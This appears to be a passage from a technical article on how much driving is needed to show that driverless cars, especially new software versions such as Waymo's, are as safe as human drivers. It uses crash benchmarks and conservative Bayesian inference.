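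The California DMV requires another 25,000 supervised miles for some changes to a driverless testing permit, including new types of road, new areas, a different vehicle model and an increase in maximum speed of more than 15 mph. If no events occur over that distance, the upper bound on the event rate is about one per 8,300 miles. Software updates are not on the DMV's list, so a company can retrain its driving software without repeating any of the required mileage, unless the update also makes one of the listed changes.

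### Comparing crashes directly

A company with a large driverless fleet can count crashes without deciding what a safety driver prevented. The main difficulty is finding a fair human benchmark. Jäger and colleagues compared Waymo's driverless cars in San Francisco with human ride-hail drivers there between 2016 and 2018. The human benchmark covered 5.6 million miles and excluded certain high-speed roads.

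The researchers wanted to compare only crashes that each driver had caused. One party is usually mainly responsible for a two-vehicle crash, so they doubled the average distance between human crashes. By this estimate, human drivers caused one crash every 30,829 miles, and one with a meaningful risk of injury every 170,054 miles. The researchers then read the reports of Waymo's 21 crashes and judged that its cars had caused five.

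Let *M* be the human distance per crash, *T* the distance Waymo drove and *x* the number of crashes its cars caused. The confidence that Waymo's rate is no higher than the human rate is

$$C=1-\sum_{k=0}^{x}\frac{e^{-T/M}(T/M)^k}{k!}$$

Over 1,240,569 miles, human drivers would have caused about 7.3 crashes with a meaningful risk of injury. Jäger and colleagues thought Waymo had caused at most two. The table extends their calculation to other counts.

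| Injury-risk crashes caused by Waymo | Confidence that its rate is no higher than the human rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% |
| 1 | 99.4% |
| 2 | 97.6% |
| 3 | 93.2% |
| 5 | 74% |

The result depends on how Jäger and colleagues classified a few crashes. If they had put one more crash in the injury-risk category, the confidence would have fallen below 95%. Some reports lacked basic information such as speed. When a car had hit cardboard debris, they could not tell whether it would have reacted correctly to a person or an animal.

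The evidence on crashes of all severities is much stronger and doesn't require assigning blame. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 80 crashes over the distance, compared with the 21 that Jäger and colleagues found. They also replaced simulated replay with the pessimistic assumption that all 14 of the driverless fleet's disengagements would have been crashes caused by Waymo. Their confidence for all crashes remained above 99.98% even after they added these to the original five.

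The comparison still has weaknesses. The human data are several years older, and crashes may have been recorded differently for the two groups. Employees of Cruise and General Motors, which had an interest in a high human crash rate, helped write the benchmark study. The crash records run to February 2024, but the mileage comes from disengagement reports that end in November 2023 and exclude commercial service, so this mismatch probably overstates Waymo's crash rate.

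Waymo's own comparisons cover far more driving. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano and colleagues, 2025) found that the company's driverless cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious or worse injuries than human drivers did, based on human crash records from the same cities. In November 2026, Potter reported Waymo's more recent claim of 95% fewer serious crashes.

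A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Suppose human drivers have one serious crash every 5 million miles. Over Waymo's 271 million driverless miles, they would have about 54, and a 95% reduction would leave about three. The 95% range for a count of three runs from fewer than one to about nine, or a reduction of 84% to 99%. The human benchmark would have to be about six times too high before chance could plausibly explain the remaining difference, and almost 20 times too high for there to be no difference.

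Errors in the benchmark are therefore a bigger concern than chance. Human drivers may travel at different times or on more dangerous roads, and police never hear about some of their crashes. Waymo's researchers try to adjust for such differences, but the company has a commercial interest in the result. Independent researchers would need detailed mileage by road, time and software version to check it fully. The 2025 study also left out freeways, so it could not have revealed the problem with freeway construction zones.

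Waymo's 271 million miles are too few to show that its cars have a lower rate of fatal crashes than human drivers. Even without a single death, that distance would fall just short of the one in the RAND calculation. With one death, the 95% upper bound would be 1.75 deaths per 100 million miles, well above the human rate of 1.09. If the cars' true fatality rate were half the human rate, Waymo would need roughly 1.7 billion miles for an 80% chance of showing that it was lower.

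## Combining a forecast with evidence on the current version

Neither a disengagement trend nor a feasible amount of driving can show by itself that a new version of a car is safe enough. Zhao and colleagues suggest combining the two by using a growth model to form a starting belief about how often the current version fails dangerously, then updating that belief with results from testing that version. They consider this an appropriate use of extrapolation, provided the assessor can justify the starting belief.

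### Convenient starting beliefs

Prior confidence is the probability an assessor gives to a claim before a test, and posterior confidence is the probability after it. Standard Bayesian inference requires a probability for every possible failure rate. Few assessors have evidence that detailed, so they often choose a convenient curve that fits the little they know. If the test produces no events, the choice of curve can determine the result.

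Suppose the evidence supports 90% confidence that a car's fatality rate is at most 1.09 in 10 billion miles, a hundredth of the human rate. An assessor might represent this with an exponential distribution that has 90% of its probability below that rate, because it is easy to work with. Under that distribution, the chance that the car is worse than a human driver is one in $10^{100}$. The assessor would then be practically certain, before the first test mile, that the car is safer than human drivers, despite starting with a 10% doubt about the lower rate.

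Even supposedly neutral priors can lead to very different mileage requirements. To claim with 95% confidence that a car matches human drivers, an assessor who starts with a uniform prior needs about 275 million fatality-free miles, the same as in the RAND calculation. With the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, the figure is about 176 million, almost 100 million fewer, although neither prior contains any evidence about the car.

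### The worst case by hand

In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only beliefs that the evidence can support. Many priors fit those beliefs, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest posterior confidence. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) applied it to road testing, and the 2020 study extended it to new versions and new cities.

The main prior belief, held with confidence θ, is that the fatality rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε, here 1.09 fatalities per 10 billion miles. The claim is that the rate is no higher than the human rate *p*, 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. The car then drives *n* miles without a fatality.

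To find the worst prior, consider the safe cars first. Among rates that meet the goal, a clean run is least likely at ε itself, so the worst prior puts all of θ there. Among rates that violate the claim, a clean run is most likely just above *p*, so the remaining 1 − θ goes there. Rates between ε and *p* get nothing, because they would support the claim. The assessor is left with two possible cars, and the posterior confidence is

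$$C=\frac{\theta e^{-\varepsilon n}}{\theta e^{-\varepsilon n}+(1-\theta)e^{-pn}}$$

Setting *C* to 95% and solving for *n* gives

$$n=\frac{1}{p-\varepsilon}\ln\frac{19(1-\theta)}{\theta}$$

| Prior confidence in the goal (θ) | Fatality-free miles for 95% confidence of matching humans |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 94% | 18 million |
| 95% or more | none |

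The 90% row starts with a weight of 90 for a car that meets the goal and 10 for a car at the human rate. Over 69 million miles, the first car has a 99% chance of a clean run and the second has a 47% chance. Multiplying the weights by these chances gives about 89 and 4.7, and 89 is 95% of the total.

The last row shows how much the method depends on θ. An assessor who starts at 95% needs no road test. The method is conservative in how it uses the stated beliefs, but it offers no protection if those beliefs are too optimistic.

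With 90% confidence that the car meets the goal, lowering that goal from a hundred times as safe as a human driver to ten times raises the required distance only from 69 to 76 million miles. The requirement rises to 137 million miles if the goal is twice as safe, and to 685 million if it is only 10% safer, because a long clean run then hardly distinguishes a car that meets the goal from one that is only as safe as a human driver. The method never supports a claim stricter than the goal, however far the car drives.

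A single death greatly changes the required mileage. Zhao and colleagues assume that no car can have a fatality rate below one in $10^{15}$ miles, because a tyre or engine can always fail. With one fatality, the worst prior places the 90% probability at that floor instead of at the goal. A death is almost impossible at the floor, so observing one is strong evidence that the car is not that safe. By their formula, the requirement becomes about 1.6 billion miles. With a floor of one in $10^{12}$, it would be about 920 million, so the requirement now depends on a floor that nobody can measure precisely.

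### Moving to a new version

Waymo's driverless cars in Los Angeles and the Bay Area would take about seven months to drive 69 million miles at their early 2026 pace. A company will usually have changed the software by then. The assessor therefore needs a second belief, a confidence φ that the new version's fatality rate is no higher than the old one's.

Each version now has its own unknown rate, and the worst prior puts weight on three possibilities: both versions meet the goal, both are slightly worse than human drivers, or the old one is almost perfect and the new one is slightly worse than human drivers. The table shows these weights for θ = 90%, before any driving and after 69 million clean miles on the old version.

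| | φ = 99%: before | After | φ = 80%: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both meet the goal | 89% | 93.9% | 70% | 73.8% |
| Both slightly worse than humans | 10% | 5.0% | 10% | 5.0% |
| Old almost perfect, new slightly worse than humans | 1% | 1.1% | 20% | 21.2% |

The old miles halve the second possibility but do nothing against the third, since an almost perfect old version would also have had a clean record. Only driving the new version can reduce that weight. If the old version has driven $n_A$ clean miles and the new one $n_B$, the confidence that the new one matches human drivers is approximately

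$$C=\frac{(\theta+\varphi-1)e^{-\varepsilon(n_A+n_B)}}{(\theta+\varphi-1)e^{-\varepsilon(n_A+n_B)}+(1-\theta)e^{-p(n_A+n_B)}+(1-\varphi)e^{-pn_B}}$$

With φ = 99%, the new version needs another 19 million clean miles. With φ = 80%, Zhao and colleagues report around 170 million, and the formula gives 177 million.

In the second result, the new version needs more than twice the 69 million miles that the old version needed, even though it is probably no worse and the calculation includes the old version's record. The requirement is higher because the assessor starts with less confidence in the new version. The 69 million figure assumes 90% confidence that the version being tested meets the goal, and the assessor has that confidence only in the old version. For the new version, the two beliefs together guarantee only 70%, so the assessor can't ignore the record and start again at 69 million miles.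 Starting from 70% with no record would require 194 million miles, so including the old version's record saves only 17 million.

φ has to be about 95% for the old record and the comparison to provide as much support as a fresh 90% belief in the new version. The claim in these calculations is only that the car is as safe as human drivers. One sentence in the study describes the claim as the car being 100 times safer than humans, but that is the engineering goal.

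More driving on the old version cannot make up for low confidence (φ) that the new version is at least as safe. With φ = 80%, the new version always needs at least 160 million miles, and the requirement starts to rise again after several hundred million miles on the old version, because a better old record makes it more plausible that the old version was exceptionally good and the new one is not. With φ = 99%, about 93 million clean miles on the old version would remove the need to test the new one at all. A company could then release an untested update based on someone's estimate that the chance of it being less safe is only 1%.

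### What a growth forecast would have to supply

A growth model could provide θ, but not from the data California published. It would require a corrected count of hazardous events, which Zhao and colleagues think better monitoring and log analysis could produce.

The model would have to output probabilities for the event rate, not only a median distance to the next event. Suppose it gives 90% confidence that the invented car has at most one hazardous event per 40,000 miles, and the company wants to claim at most one per 20,000 with 95% confidence. Under the conservative formula, the company then needs 30,000 event-free miles on the current version, which the fleet of 55 drives in under three days. The classical calculation requires 60,000.

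That advantage disappears if the forecast does not account for the latest update. In the earlier example, 15% of updates made the car worse. Allowing for this, the assessor can have only 75% prior confidence, which raises the requirement to 74,000 miles. The test is then longer with the forecast than the classical test, although the two kinds of confidence mean different things.

The model must also be well calibrated at the level of confidence the assessor uses. Zhao and colleagues want evidence that its "99% confidence" statements have generally been correct or erred on the cautious side, and they note that researchers have rarely tested growth models at such levels. The u-plots for Waymo cover the whole range of probabilities, and even if a plot stays within 0.06 of the diagonal, the model's stated confidence can still be wrong by several percentage points at the extreme.

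Directly checking that a model's 99% statements hold at least 99% of the time would take hundreds of forecasts. Showing this with 95% confidence requires 299 forecasts without a miss, or 473 with one. A model whose statements hold exactly 99% of the time would get through 299 forecasts without a miss only one time in 20. A more realistic test might allow 12 misses in about 970 forecasts, but passing it would show only that the statements hold at least 98% of the time. These calculations also assume that forecasts are independent, but successive forecasts from a growth model share most of their data.

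Waymo's 528 disengagements would be enough for the smaller tests, but hazardous events are rarer. Waymo's Phoenix data had one real or simulated contact every 130,000 miles, and at that rate it would take 39 million miles to collect 299 events. Waymo's test cars in California would need almost 12 years to drive that far at their 2025 pace, and the software would change many times in that period.

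Collecting more events of the same kind also does little to show whether a model's probabilities for the event rate are right, because an analyst can observe the distance to the next event but never the rate itself. Suppose a model assigns a 1% chance to a rate of one event per 50,000 miles instead of one per 100,000, and the true chance is 5%. The average distance between events would be 97,500 miles, compared with the model's prediction of 99,500. An analyst would need roughly 15,000 events to detect the difference reliably.

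The required belief also concerns a rate far below any in the California reports. Waymo's test cars had one disengagement per 19,234 miles in 2025. The goal of 1.09 deaths per 10 billion miles means one death per 9.2 billion miles, which is about 480,000 times rarer. To use the disengagement rate as evidence that it meets this goal, the company would have to show that fewer than one disengagement in 480,000 would lead to a death without a safety driver, but it had only 174 disengagements that year. Even the easier goal of being ten times as safe as human drivers requires deaths to be 48,000 times rarer than the disengagements. A growth forecast might therefore support a belief about hazardous events, but the belief about deaths needs other evidence.

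### Evidence that an update does no harm

The comparison between versions needs its own evidence. Under IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, past operation counts as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, consider this too strict, because a small change makes old experience less relevant but still useful. They describe several arguments that a new version is no worse, but each leaves some doubt.

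If the new version differs only by fixes for known faults, the doubt should reflect how often such fixes have made similar systems worse. If three of 20 such updates were harmful, φ is 85%. After 69 million clean miles on the old version, the new one needs another 150 million.

Testing before release can improve this. Suppose regression tests and simulation catch nine out of ten harmful updates and never reject a good one. Of 20 updates, all 17 good ones and an average of 0.3 of the 3 harmful ones reach the road, so φ rises to 98% and the requirement falls to 31 million miles. To justify the nine-in-ten figure, the company could plant known faults in the software and count how many the tests find. But planted faults may be easier to find than those that retraining introduces, and the tests must catch updates that increase fatal crashes, not just software errors in general.

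Simulation can create situations that are missing from a library of old ones, but the company has to show that the results carry over to the road. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* calls for a firmer basis for deciding when to stop such tests, how much risk remains and whether the simulation is realistic enough.

Testers can get more from a test by making it harder than real driving. Suppose a car has eight failures per million miles in rain and one in dry weather. If half the test miles are in rain, the car has 4.5 failures per million test miles. It would have only 1.7 in a service with 10% of its miles in rain, so a good result in the test supports a claim about the service. As Salako and colleagues point out, this works only if the rain in the test resembles real rain and the testers have correctly identified which conditions are hard. If the car instead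 does worse in dry weather, because low sun dazzles its cameras, the same test makes it look safer than it is.

A company might also support the comparison by limiting what it retrains. For example, it could leave the part of the network that detects pedestrians unchanged while it retrains the part that plans routes. But leaving one part unchanged is not enough if it interacts badly with a new one, as in Waymo's school-bus fault.

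A company can make a stronger argument if it adds a verified safety subsystem, such as an independent monitor that can stop the car safely. In principle, the new version then fails only in situations where the old one would have failed too. The monitor may still cause harm itself, for instance by braking suddenly in front of a lorry. Engineers can verify the subsystem by conventional methods if it does not use machine learning. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing θ on what fraction of similar systems that passed similar verification later proved free of safety faults.

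This argument is easiest to make when a company adds a monitor and changes nothing else, since retraining the main software can make the monitor less effective. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) describes a model for calculating the likelihood of a fatal accident under a range of operating conditions when monitors and perception are imperfect. A company could run such a model before and after retraining, but it would first have to measure how often the monitor fails in each kind of situation.

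Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) offer templates for the written safety argument, including one for safety monitors and one for changes to a system over time. Assessors list the reasons each claim might be false, called defeaters, and the company has to answer them. This makes it harder to pick 99% for φ without accounting for the remaining doubts, but it does not produce a value for φ.

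The number of test miles needed also depends on exactly how the beliefs are worded. Salako and colleagues use a human fatality rate rounded to one in 100 million miles. By their formulas, with φ = 95% and 75.5 million clean miles on the old version, the new version needs about 79 million miles if the 90% confidence in the goal applies only to the old version, but about 51 million if it applies to both. In the second case, raising φ does not reduce the miles needed if it stays below 90%, as in a rise from 80% to 89%. They warn that assessors must choose the wording that fits the evidence, not the one that gives the most favourable answer.

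### Releasing a new version in stages

Much of the later work aims to use a record of safe operation without first requiring proof of a tiny fatality rate. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues developed a conservative method for a system that replaces an older, presumably worse one in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022) applied the approach to cars in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, because repeating a large road test for every version seems impractical.

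*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2021) describes how a company can gain more modest confidence early. A few cars drive first, and their safe operation supports using a somewhat larger fleet. In a simplified version of this argument, the assessor is 90% confident that the car will never cause a fatal crash, and knows nothing about the fatal crash rate if it can cause one. The chance of completing the first stage without a fatal crash is then at least 90%. Suppose each later stage doubles the total mileage. If there has been no fatal crash so far, the chance of completing the next stage without one is at least 97%. In Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 calculation, an assessor with no prior preference would put that chance at only 50%.

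The first stage is still the most dangerous, because the assessor has a 10% doubt about the main claim and no limit on how bad the car might be if that claim is wrong. Strigini (2025) recommends adding a weaker backup claim for this case. If the assessor is practically certain that the rate is below one fatal crash in 10 million miles, the risk over the first million miles falls from as much as 10% to about 1%. The backup claim eventually stops helping, because the safe driving has already ruled out the rates that it excludes.

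### Where conservative results can still be too optimistic

The calculations so far treat each mile as an independent trial with the same risk. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, studied the effect of having some doubt about independence. In their example, an assessor of a nuclear plant's safety system allows a 5% chance that failures come in clusters. As failure-free tests accumulate, the lowest justifiable confidence first rises almost as quickly as it would with independent tests, then peaks and falls towards zero.

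A bad system with strongly clustered failures can pass a very long test. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a car's system is bad, and half of that chance involves failures so clustered that a clean run is almost certain. No amount of clean driving can then raise confidence in the system above 90/95, or just under 95%. Waymo's freeway incidents suggest that this concern is realistic. A company has to investigate such clusters directly, because more miles of the same kind won't remove the doubt.

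Popov (2025) argues in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic* that using a single rate for all roads can also make conservative inference too optimistic. Suppose only 5% of the 69 million clean miles were on freeways, but the planned service will do half its driving there. A car that never causes a death on streets but has twice the human fatality rate on freeways would match the human average in service. It would have a 93% chance of passing the test, compared with 47% for a car at the human rate everywhere. If the assessor's 10% doubt concerns this kind of car, passing the test raises confidence from 90% to only 91%, rather than 95%.

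Popov's alternative, presented in *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)* (2025), gives each operating condition its own accident rate and treats the mix of conditions as uncertain too. In some of his invented examples, the predicted accident rate rises even though the car has had no accidents. However, the assessor must supply a full prior for every condition, which requires the detailed beliefs that the conservative method was designed to avoid. The simplest version also assumes that learning about one condition gives no information about the others.

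Salako and Muhammad reply that the results would have been conservative if the analysis had accounted for the operating conditions. The guarantee of conservatism covers only the evidence and statistical model that the assessor puts in. In their safety monitor example, the assessor may have only a lower limit on the total failure rate. The worst prior can then give good monitors no chance of missing a hazard, so a single missed hazard rules out every good monitor and no later run of successes can restore confidence. An assessor who knows that a failure occurred, but not its type, would wrongly conclude that a finite run of successes is enough. When the types of failure are unknown, they recommend calculating the result for every possible combination of types and using the lowest.

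A prior that is conservative for one quantity also may not be conservative for another. After 476 million fatality-free miles with θ = 90%, the two-car prior behind the earlier table gives an expected 1.2 deaths per 10 billion miles, while a different prior that fits the same beliefs gives 1.9. Zhao and colleagues therefore warn against predicting the number of deaths from the prior that is the worst case for confidence in a bound.

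The hardest problem is still finding a basis for the confidence figures. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a car with unchanged software that moves from winter to summer driving. Difficult situations make up 14% of its driving in winter and 9% in summer, and they give this difference as a reason for 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous. The difference does support that conclusion, but it fits 85% or 95% confidence equally well. With their figures, 1,000 failure-free situations in winter replace only about 120 in summer. They leave software updates to future work, and Salako and Muhammad say that their own results also apply only between significant updates unless extended further.
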